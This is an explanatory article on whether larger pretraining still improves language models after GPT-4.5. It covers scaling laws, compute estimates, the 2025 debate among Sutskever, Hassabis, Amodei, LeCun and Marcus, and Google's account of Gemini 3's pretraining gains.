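# Evidence after GPT-4.5 that larger pretraining still improves AI models

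## Pretraining, its scaling laws and the doubts left by GPT-4.5

Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage in building a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In this stage, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words. For years AI companies improved their models largely by using more computing power, larger networks and more text in pretraining. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, and many observers took its cool reception as a sign that this method had reached its limit. Later evidence, much of it from 2026, has reopened the debate over whether pretraining has kept improving. If it has, a second question is whether the improvement came from more compute or from better data and methods.

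### How a frontier model is made

Software splits text into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones, and a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers. After each prediction, training adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the true next token.

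The leading labs publish little about how they train their models. One exception is Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model that the company built from scratch. Pretraining used 30 trillion tokens of web pages, public code, books, academic papers and news, and ran on about 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. This stage produces a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or work through a problem at length.

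Mid-training came next, with another 3.55 trillion tokens. The task is still next-token prediction, but the data is more selective, and in Microsoft's case it leaned towards science, mathematics and code. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and uses it for any intermediate phase that mixes specialised data with general data and is shorter than pretraining. Labs usually also lower the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. According to *ReMiT* (2026), the rate drops quickly from its pretraining plateau to nearly zero, which helps the model absorb the better data. Mid-training is also used to lengthen the text a model can take in at once, according to the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025). After this stage, Microsoft's model could read 256,000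 tokens.

Microsoft AI counts both stages towards its "base model". So when a lab announces a better base model, some of the gain may come from the carefully chosen last tenth of the tokens and have little to do with scale.

Post-training covers everything after that. *Scaling Laws* (Patel, Nishball and colleagues, 2024), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes its two main parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on a curated set of prompts with good answers, and the quality of the examples matters more than their number. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and the training procedure rewards the good ones. When the reward depends on something a computer can check, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem or code that passes its tests, the result is a "reasoning model", which writes out a long chain of working before it answers.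 Microsoft ran reinforcement learning for thousands of steps on separate specialist models for science and mathematics, for coding, and for helpfulness and safety, then merged them into one model.

### What log-perplexity measures

The standard score for pretraining is log-perplexity, also known as pretraining loss or cross-entropy loss. Lower scores are better. For example, if each word in the text "The sky is blue" is one token, a model might give "The" a probability of 0.25 as the opening word, then give "sky" 0.1, "is" 0.5 and "blue" 0.8. The natural logarithms of these probabilities, with the minus signs removed, are 1.39, 2.30, 0.69 and 0.22. The model's log-perplexity on this text is their average, 1.15.

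Perplexity is e raised to that average, here about 3.2, so the model's predictions were about as uncertain as an even choice among three words. Each number determines the other, so *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, treats perplexity and cross-entropy loss as equivalent. No model can reach zero loss on real text, because the writer could have continued differently, for example by calling the sky grey.

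Labs measure the loss on held-out text, which they keep out of the training data. Microsoft AI steers its pretraining with nearly 40 collections of such text, which it prefers to exam-style benchmarks for practical reasons. The loss takes little compute to measure. A base model may fail a multiple-choice test even when it has learned the answer, because it has not picked up the format. Public benchmarks also leak, often with solutions, into the web pages and code that models train on. However, the losses of two models are comparable only if they are measured on the same text and, for per-token figures, if both models split that text into tokens the same way.

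### What ten times the compute buys

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts this loss from the size of the model, the amount of data and the compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss fell along smooth curves as each of the three grew, over more than six orders of magnitude. They also gave the field its rule of thumb for counting compute:

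C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations in training (FLOP), N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about another 4N, which gives the factor of six. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow applied the rule to GPT-4, using reported but unconfirmed figures of 280 billion parameters in use per token and 13 trillion tokens, and got about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

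With a fixed budget, a lab can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues favoured size: for ten times the compute, a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with a model named Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, a model four times its size, on the same compute. Their formula for the loss has become the standard one:

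L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite training data. Their sum is the reducible loss, the only part that more compute can lower.

The original constants turned out to be slightly off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph, fitted the curve again and found that the original fitting software had stopped too early. The two versions are:

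- Original fit: L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849
- Refit: L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The refit implies about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, which is the ratio Chinchilla actually had. The original constants imply about 70.

Now for the part that bears on GPT-4.5. If a lab always splits its compute in the best proportion, both penalties shrink at the same rate, as C raised to the power −αβ/(α+β). That exponent is −0.155 with the original constants and −0.178 with the refit. Multiply compute by ten and the reducible loss falls to 70 percent of its former value, or 66 percent. So a tenfold larger run removes about a third of what is left to remove, and the next tenfold removes about a third of the remainder. Starting from Chinchilla, and growing model and data equally, the refit gives these values:

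| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss | Fall from previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 | |
| 5.9 × 10^24 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 | 0.053 |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 | 0.035 |
| 5.9 × 10^26 | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.046 | 1.863 | 0.023 |

The first step takes ten times as much compute and lowers the total loss by under 3 percent. The next step takes ten times more again and lowers the loss by less. The scaling law predicts these diminishing returns, so a modest improvement from a model trained with far more compute is not evidence that the law has failed. Evidence of failure would be a loss clearly above the curve the law predicts.

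A small fall in loss is not necessarily a small change in the model, because the loss is an average per token and the differences compound. With a loss lower by 0.053, a model gives a typical passage of a thousand tokens a probability about 10^23 times higher. The formula doesn't predict whether that makes the model noticeably more useful.

The table is an illustration, not a forecast for any real model. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to models of at most about 16 billion parameters, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that its predictions get worse as the gap widens between the runs used to fit it and the run being predicted. The formula's constants are also specific to one training recipe and one body of text. Better data or a better architecture lowers the curve, so a lab can reach the same loss with less compute. Microsoft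 AI measures this gain by how much more compute its old recipe would have needed to match the new one's loss, so a gain of 1.3 means 30 percent more. A falling loss alone therefore doesn't show whether a lab used more compute or improved its data or methods.

### Total and active parameters

Model size has become harder to define since Chinchilla. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many separate blocks, called "experts", and a small routing network selects a few of them for each token. Microsoft's model has 512 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and uses eight of them per token. It has about a trillion parameters, of which about 35 billion are active for each token.

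Active parameters determine the arithmetic per token, so they are the N in 6ND and drive much of the cost of serving users. Total parameters determine how much the model can store and how much memory it needs, but they are a poor measure of training compute. Microsoft's model has a trillion total parameters and came out three years after GPT-4, yet by the 6ND rule its two stages of next-token training come to about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the estimate for GPT-4.

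Adding experts is one way to lower the loss without adding compute. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports that, at every compute budget tested, sparser models (those that use a smaller share of their parameters per token) reached a lower loss, with more total and fewer active parameters at the optimum. But a lower loss did not always improve reasoning. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), the pretraining loss kept falling as total parameters grew, while results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, got worse past a certain point. Models with more active parameters did better on GSM8K.

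Labs also depart from the Chinchilla ratio on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for reaching the lowest training loss on a fixed training budget. A company with many users pays for every token the model produces, so it may prefer a smaller model trained for much longer. Microsoft's main runs use 500 to 1,000 tokens per active parameter. "Larger pretraining" can therefore mean a bigger model, more training data for a model of the same size, or both.

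### GPT-4.5 and its reception

OpenAI made GPT-4.5 larger in the expectation that it would be better, but did not disclose its parameter count or training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), each whole number in the GPT series had historically meant about 100 times more training compute, so the name suggests that GPT-4.5 used about ten times more than GPT-4.

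OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), the launch announcement of February 27, called the model the company's "largest and best model for chat yet" and stressed its broader knowledge and more natural conversation. GPT-4.5 scored 62.5 percent on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, against 38.2 percent for GPT-4o, OpenAI's existing general model. Human testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's in 57 to 63 percent of comparisons, depending on the type of query. GPT-4.5 compared less favorably with o3-mini, a small and far cheaper reasoning model that OpenAI included in the same results.

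| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (coding) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 won only on the last of these. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reported that it cost developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. OpenAI said it was unsure whether it would keep offering the model to them. The comparison was a somewhat unfair test of pretraining, since o3-mini had gone through reasoning reinforcement learning and GPT-4.5 had not, but it was a fair enough guide to where to spend more money. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025), published the next day, described an approach that faced enormous costs, diminishing returns and a shortage of good data.

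Researchers were worried about running out of data before GPT-4.5. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecast that models would be training on roughly all public human text between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if labs kept training small models for longer than the Chinchilla ratio suggests. Under the scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute calls for about three times as much text. Patel and colleagues, who dismissed talk of an end to scaling in December 2024, still granted that the web was growing more slowly than compute and that the best sources, such as textbooks, were used up. Members of the GPT-4.5 team said much the same in a recorded discussion. According to Weights & Biases' summary, *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, they were "no longer compute constrained" on their best models, and expected progress to come from learning more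 from the same data, 10 or 20 percent at a time. Villalobos and colleagues also suggested possible ways round the shortage, including model-generated text and data from other fields. But in early 2025 these were still hopes, and some prominent researchers were already saying that the era of pretraining was over.

### Three claims in one phrase

The claim that larger pretraining still helps can mean that the loss keeps falling, that capability rises as the loss falls, or that the gain is worth the cost. GPT-4.5's critics and defenders often failed to distinguish these meanings. Each has to be tested separately for every later model, from Gemini 3 to the large models of 2026.

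The narrowest claim is that loss, measured as log-perplexity on held-out text, keeps falling as labs put more into pretraining. The reception of GPT-4.5 was almost no evidence for or against this, because the public saw benchmark scores but no loss figures. OpenAI released a series of loss figures only in November 2026. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the series as proof that there is no plateau, and Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that the loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026.

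The claim about capability, that models with a lower loss also do better at things people want done, needs its own evidence, because the mathematics results for sparse models show that the link can fail. Inferring a lower loss from better capability is also risky, because capability can rise with no change in the loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared downloadable reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, still rose 52 percent as fast as the best downloadable models' scores did (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading labs' closed models. If it does, a jump in benchmark scores is weak evidence about pretraining unless something else rules out post-training as the source.

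GPT-4.5 did the most damage to the claim about cost. The chips used for pretraining could instead train reasoning models, run experiments or serve customers. Epoch AI estimated, from limited data, that new reasoning methods let a lab cut pretraining compute about tenfold and keep the same performance. In its example, $20 million of pretraining with $2 million of well-spent post-training matches $200 million of pretraining with $2 million of older post-training. Epoch concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though it performed better on many useful tasks.

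Epoch AI did not expect post-training to remain the better investment, however. Tripling post-training was cheap because it had often cost only a hundredth as much as pretraining. Once the two cost similar amounts, tripling post-training would cost about as much as tripling the whole training budget, and it would again be reasonable to spend more on pretraining. If that is right, a very large base model could be a poor investment in early 2025 and a good one in 2026, even if the scaling law stayed the same.

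## The 2025 dispute among researchers over whether pretraining had run its course

The dispute began some months before GPT-4.5 was released. Late in 2024, Bloomberg and The Information reported that recent large training runs had disappointed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. SemiAnalysis replied that Anthropic's unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus had scaled as it should, and that Anthropic preferred to use it to generate training data for a smaller model. Lee (2024), in *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, suspected that both accounts were right. Lee reasoned that if the larger model had been dramatically better, Anthropic would have sold it at a high price, much as OpenAI had just begun charging $200 a month for its best reasoning model. This is a reasonable guess about whether the model was worth selling, but it is weaker evidence about scaling, because a model can match its predicted loss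 exactly and still be a poor product.

Over the next year well-known researchers lined up on both sides, and often they were not talking about the same thing.

### Sutskever's talk on the end of pretraining

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, did as much as anyone to establish that bigger networks and more data make better models. On 13 December 2024, he accepted an award at NeurIPS, the biggest machine learning conference, for a 2014 paper written with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. He told the audience that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end" (Dastin, 2024, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*).

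Sutskever argued that data would limit pretraining. Compute keeps growing because chips, algorithms and clusters keep improving, but "we have but one internet". In the transcript that xiyuanyang-code posted in *Pre-Training-Is-Dead?*, he called data the fossil fuel of AI and said the field had reached "peak data". He listed what people were trying next: agents, synthetic data (text that models write for other models to train on), and letting a model compute for longer before it answers. He did not claim that the loss had stopped falling or that bigger models had stopped getting better. By "as we know it", he meant the recipe in which each model trains on much more web text than the last. He predicted that this recipe would end, but gave no date.

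The refitted Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of how much a data limit would reduce the gains from scaling. Suppose a lab has trained a model of 700 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens, and no more text exists. The data term of the loss then stays at 0.032, however much the lab spends. Ten times more compute, all of it used for a larger model, would still lower the loss by 0.020, compared with 0.023 if the data could grow too. The next tenfold increase would lower it by 0.009 instead of 0.015, and the one after that by 0.004 instead of 0.010. The exact figures deserve little trust at these sizes, but the pattern supports Sutskever in the long run and leaves the labs some room to improve in the short run. With a fixed stock of text, the gains shrink over several very expensive steps, and a lab that finds more or better data can keep them going longer.

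Sutskever had been moving towards this view for a while. In April 2023, in Stanford eCorner's *The Future of Deep Learning*, he said he expected progress to continue but at a different pace, because large runs now took more time and infrastructure. While still at OpenAI, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the data situation was "still quite good", a remark Lee pointed to after the talk. By autumn 2024 he was saying that the gains from pretraining had plateaued, but he did not oppose scaling itself. "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever," he said, as quoted in CFG's *No, deep learning is probably not hitting a wall*.

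### The "age of research"

Sutskever went further in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Ilya Sutskever*. By then he was running Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with $3 billion in funding and no product. He called the years from roughly 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and thought research was now coming back, "just with big computers". He said companies had loved pretraining because it was a low-risk way to invest, since adding compute and data produced a better model. He doubted this approach would bring much more progress. A model with 100 times the scale "would be different, for sure", he said, but he did not believe it would transform everything.

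He also mentioned that Google's Gemini team seemed to have found a way to get more out of pretraining. He was probably referring to a post about Gemini 3 by Vinyals, his co-author on the prize-winning paper. So his prediction that pretraining would end was not based on a belief that it had already stopped working.

His main concern was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". One of his examples was a coding assistant that fixes a bug by introducing a second one, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. He compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He said a student who does nearly as well after 100 hours will probably have the better career.

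He blamed this on reinforcement learning. Labs have to choose the tasks for it, and he suspected that they choose ones that resemble the benchmarks they want to do well on. Pretraining avoids this problem because labs use all the data they can get. More data, he said, makes a model better at everything "more or less uniformly", so this part of the interview favors pretraining. His other complaint, which does apply to pretraining, was that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows far less than a model, but knows it more deeply and avoids mistakes that models still make.

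In an interview, Ilya Sutskever said he expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", and gave 5 to 20 years for a system that learns as well as a person. Three days later he posted a clarification on X. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he said scaling would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but "something important" would still be missing. The Decoder called this walking back his comments, though he had already said in the interview that current methods would continue to improve without being "it". The clarification did change his prediction that they would peter out, which is hard to reconcile with progress that won't stall.

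### Hassabis and Amodei on continued scaling

The heads of two leading labs argued, at least in public, that pretraining had not run its course. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in December 2025 of scaling current systems that "we must push that to the maximum", according to The Hans India's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Backs Maximum AI Scaling in the Race to AGI*. Hassabis defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have. The next month he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that talk of a slowdown had puzzled his team, who had seen great improvements throughout. He granted "some truth" in the worry about data, but said that "you can wring more juice out of the existing architectures and data" and that there was plenty of room left for gains in pretraining, post-training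 and reasoning.

Hassabis added that when he speaks of scaling up, "that also involves innovation". Getting more out of the same data is different from making the run ten times larger, so his remarks show more clearly that better pretraining helps than that larger pretraining does.

At a conference on 3 December 2025, an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, whether AGI would need breakthroughs as big as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. "I think scaling is going to get us there," he answered, according to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*. In February 2026 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Dario Amodei*, that he still held what he had called in 2017 the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which says that clever new methods matter little compared with a few basic inputs. His list included raw compute, the quantity,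 quality and breadth of data, the length of training, and an objective that can keep scaling. He said that pretraining was "continuing to give us gains" and that reinforcement learning now showed the same pattern, with scores rising in proportion to the logarithm of training time.

When "scaling" covers so much, including better data as well as more compute, it becomes hard to refute. Lockwood made a related complaint about Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which contrasts the public's recurring belief that AI is "hitting a wall" with a smooth underlying rise in capability. Lockwood saw this as a reinterpretation of the scaling laws, much like those that kept Moore's law alive in the chip industry. The complaint is fair, because Kaplan's and Hoffmann's laws predict pretraining loss, and a smooth rise in overall capability could have other causes.

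Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, also said in late 2025 that pretraining had room left. All three men had models to sell, and outsiders couldn't check their claims against loss curves from these labs until much later.

### The sceptics outside the labs

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. At Davos in January 2026, he said, "We're never going to get to human-level intelligence by training LLMs" (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). He argued that language models have done well "because language is easy", and that although they can pass the bar exam, there are still no domestic robots or fully self-driving cars. In his view, they lack a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen next and what an action will cause.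 He said a system can't plan without one, and he could not imagine building agents that way. His objection therefore has little to do with how much anyone spends on pretraining. His company hopes to learn world models from video.

LeCun could be right about all of this while the pretraining loss keeps falling for another decade.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, made two different claims about scaling. On 19 February 2025, eight days before GPT-4.5 came out, he declared in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI after an investment of about half a trillion dollars. That was true, and nobody in this dispute would have denied it. Later that year, before GPT-5 was released, he made a stronger claim about the returns to scaling themselves, writing in *Scaling is over, the bubble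 may be deflating, LLMs still can't reason* that "Scaling has run out (like I said it would)."

After the Sutskever interview, Marcus gave his reasons at more length in *A trillion dollars is a terrible thing to waste*. He wrote that each bigger model brings "measurable improvements", but that the returns appear to be diminishing and none has solved the problems of hallucination, generalisation, planning and reasoning. He acknowledged that "it ain't over til it's over". In December, in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, he took the mood at that year's NeurIPS as vindication and repeated his 2022 concession that scaling "may well be better than anything else we currently have".

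Diminishing returns are weak evidence that pretraining has run its course, since the scaling laws predict them from the start. The list of unsolved problems is a better argument, and it concerns capability.

Sara Hooker's paper *On the slow death of scaling*, as summarized by Dubach in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, points out that Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and that the equally small Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B. In both pairs the smaller model is also newer and benefits from better data and methods. The comparisons therefore show how much those improvements can help, but not what happens when a lab makes a model larger and keeps its data and methods the same.

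tmychow tried to get closer to that comparison, using eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months of each other in 2024, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. With so little time between them, their recipes should be similar. Benchmark scores rose with pretraining compute, and when tmychow extended the trend to GPT-4.5's estimated compute, GPT-4.5 came out on the line or above it. This assumes that a curve from Meta's models applies to OpenAI's, which may not be so. Still, it is better evidence about GPT-4.5 than its reception was.

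### The run that no lab had made

A third group thought both sides were arguing too early. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from late 2025, makes this case. If GPT-5 had followed the series' earlier pattern of hundredfold increases in training compute, it would have taken about 10^27 FLOP, and nobody had clearly trained a model that large. Some suggested that Elon Musk's xAI had, but other estimates put its run closer to 10^26 FLOP.

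The obstacle was the number of chips required. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a 10^27 FLOP training run would need at least 200,000 of them, probably more. Scaling up directly from GPT-4 gives a higher figure. Leaked data suggests that GPT-4 took about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The newer H100 is about three times as powerful, so 100 times GPT-4's compute would take some 800,000 H100s for months, more chips than OpenAI had. Even on the lower figure, OpenAI would probably have had to commit around half its chips for three months, when it also needed them to serve customers and run research experiments. Josh You thought that "would be pretty irresponsible". A hundredfold increase every two years would also require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he called unrealistic. A hundredfold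 increase every three years, which requires about fivefold annual growth, might be feasible.

Labs could also get cheaper gains from reasoning. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that pretraining "isn't dead, it's just waiting for reasoning to catch up", suggesting that pretraining would be worth paying for again once the easy gains from reasoning were gone. Rohan Pandey, another former OpenAI researcher, asked people to wait for the giant data centres then under construction and "let the labs cook".

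tmychow had a further economic reason to expect a return. Reasoning models write long chains of working, and every token costs money to produce. At some point a bigger model that needs fewer tokens becomes the cheaper one to run.

This is the most persuasive explanation for why the very large models did not appear, but it is a little too generous to pretraining. By the usual compute estimates, a run of 10^27 FLOP would be only about five times larger than GPT-4.5. Scaling laws relate loss to multiples of compute, and on that scale GPT-4.5 had already covered more than half the distance from GPT-4 to 10^27 FLOP. Under the refitted formula, the remaining step would remove about a quarter of the reducible loss. That would be a worthwhile gain, but anyone who found GPT-4.5 underwhelming had some reason to expect another underwhelming model.

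Grok 4 also fits poorly with this view. According to Transformer, xAI pretrained it on more data than any previous model, yet it was not clearly better than smaller rivals. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought that xAI had tried to "brute force their way to a result" without the methods that other labs had developed. If he is right, adding compute without good training methods doesn't improve a model very much.

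### Where the positions conflict

Hassabis and Sutskever hardly disagree, although commentators usually count Hassabis among the believers and Sutskever among the doubters. Both expected current methods to keep improving but thought something was missing. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that AGI probably needs "one or two" more big innovations, in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning. He put AGI five to ten years away, which is within Sutskever's range. Kahn grouped Hassabis with LeCun at Davos because both denied that today's language models are a path to human-level intelligence. But that same week Hassabis rejected LeCun's idea that these models are a dead end. He was sure that large models would be a key component of AGI, and was unsure only whether anything else would be needed.

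Hassabis and Sutskever differed on how to spend the next billion dollars. Hassabis wanted to pursue scale and new ideas at the same time. Sutskever thought that showing a good idea works takes surprisingly little compute, and pointed out that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs.

A falling loss is compatible with nearly everything these people said, including McGrew's view, because the loss can fall on schedule while reasoning offers more improvement per dollar. It is also compatible with poor generalisation. In the refitted formula, ten times more data removes only 57 percent of the loss that comes from limited data. A person who needed ten times more lessons for each improvement of that size would count as a slow learner. Amodei finds this curve encouraging because it is smooth, while Sutskever finds it damning because it shows how inefficiently the models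 learn.

Amodei accepts that models learn less efficiently than people. He told Patel that models need trillions of tokens, while people don't see trillions of words. He called this a genuine puzzle but guessed that it "probably doesn't matter". In his account, pretraining does part of what evolution did for the human brain, and a trained model learns quickly from whatever is in its context. He expected reinforcement learning to generalise better as its training broadened, as pretraining had. GPT-1 trained on a narrow set of stories and generalised badly, while GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of the web and began to generalise. Sutskever doesn't expect broader training alone to bring the same improvement, and a pretraining loss curve can't show which of them is right.

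The other real conflict, which is easier to settle, is between Marcus, who wrote that scaling had run out in 2025, and Hassabis and Amodei, who said it was still working in their own labs.

### What 2026 could bear out or refute

Most of these positions imply something that later models could show to be wrong.

| Who | What to expect if the view is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
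| Sutskever (2024) | Gains from adding more web text dry up, and labs turn to synthetic data and longer reasoning | Large gains from simply adding more web text |
| Sutskever (2025) | Much larger models are better but still learn far less efficiently than people | A larger model, with no new method, that masters unfamiliar skills from a few examples |
| Hassabis | Pretraining keeps improving through known techniques, but continual learning needs a new idea | Pretraining gains that stop, or continual learning that arrives through scale alone |
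| Amodei | Pretraining and reinforcement learning both keep paying off, with no breakthrough on the scale of the transformer | A plateau in either one despite more compute |
| LeCun | Models trained on text stay poor at planning and at predicting the results of actions | Language-model agents that plan long tasks reliably |
| Marcus | Bigger models bring small gains and the same kinds of error | A much larger base model that makes far fewer errors with the same tools around it |
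| McGrew, Pandey and Epoch AI | Very large runs return as chips arrive, and GPT-6 uses more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5 | Labs that have the chips and still keep their base models small |

You also put a date on the last of these, expecting no new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

By 2026 the argument had shifted, as the headline of Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* suggests. The sceptics in that article are backing world models, pure reinforcement learning or neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic. They are betting that scaling will eventually reach a limit, rather than claiming that it has already stopped working.

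Marcus's own statements changed in the same way. In a May 2026 post, Marcus (2026) said that his 2022 essay had never been about AI's upper limits, only about whether "pure" scaling of language models would lead to AGI. He counted Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, as support for his view because it relies on symbolic tools such as code interpreters. He is right that the labs now rely heavily on such tools. But this claim is much easier to defend than "Scaling has run out", since almost any impressive system in 2026 uses a tool of some kind. A fair test would swap a larger base model into the same set of tools and measure how much changes.

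Marcus has also become more willing to be impressed. When OpenAI released a broad range of new mathematical results in October 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the unreleased model behind them "could be a legitimate step toward AGI", or a clever trick that works only where a computer can check the answers. OpenAI had published too little about the method for anyone to tell which. In November, after the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*. He added that the proof had taken extensive guidance from Alpöge and did not mean that AGI had arrived.

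## Gemini 3 and Google's claim of a large pretraining gain

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, nearly nine months after GPT-4.5. The same day, Oriol Vinyals, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, posted that the secret behind the model was "Improving pre-training & post-training". He wrote that the team had made a drastic jump in pretraining, contrary to the popular belief that scaling is over. He called the difference between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 "as big as we've ever seen" and said he saw no limit ahead. Kellogg reproduces the post in *Evidence that Gemini 3 is very large*.

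Vinyals said he had discussed that belief in a talk with Ilya Sutskever and Quoc Le at "NeurIPS '25", but that conference did not open until about two weeks after his post. He almost certainly meant the award talk of 13 December 2024, in which Sutskever predicted the end of pretraining "as we know it".

Vinyals was well placed to know, but he gave no figure and didn't say what he had measured. He probably meant something Google tracks during pretraining, such as the loss on held-out text, since the sentence about the delta comes under pretraining. "Improving" pretraining could mean a bigger run, a better recipe or both. He also said that Gemini 3 had gained from new algorithms in post-training, which he called "still a total greenfield".

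Kellogg also quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who described "recurring frontier lab gossip" that OpenAI had the best reinforcement learning on top of weaker pretraining, while Google's pretraining was so strong that its base model was easy to turn into a reasoning model. The gossip fits Vinyals's account but is unverified.

### Many small improvements

Sebastian Borgeaud, who led pretraining for Gemini 3, previously worked on Gopher and Chinchilla. In an interview with Matt Turck on *The MAD Podcast*, he attributed the model's progress to many improvements by a large team rather than a single breakthrough. TeamDay's *Inside Gemini 3* quotes him as saying that 150 to 200 people worked on pretraining day to day, across data, model design, infrastructure and evaluation. "We're not really building a model anymore," he said. "I think we're really building a system at this point." He also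 said his team has a "budget of complexity" and often chooses a simpler version of an idea over one that scores better, because complexity makes later progress harder.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, gave a similar account at NeurIPS in December 2025. According to notes by an attendee who posts as gdymind, someone asked him how Gemini 3 differed from Gemini 2.5. Dean answered that Gemini 3 was still a transformer and that its innovations were many small ideas combined, each worth perhaps 3, 5 or 8 percent. The team had tried them in small experiments, removing one at a time to see what each contributed.

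Gains as small as the percentages Dean describes can compound into a drastic jump. If each idea has the same effect as 5 percent more compute and the gains multiply, 47 ideas match a tenfold increase in compute. It takes 30 ideas at 8 percent each, or 78 at 3 percent. Some ideas will overlap, so the true number would be higher, and Dean may not have been talking about compute. Still, a team of 150 to 200 people could plausibly produce a few dozen small ideas. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, a tenfold gain removes about a third of the reducible loss. So Google could have made a large pretraining gain without making the run any larger.

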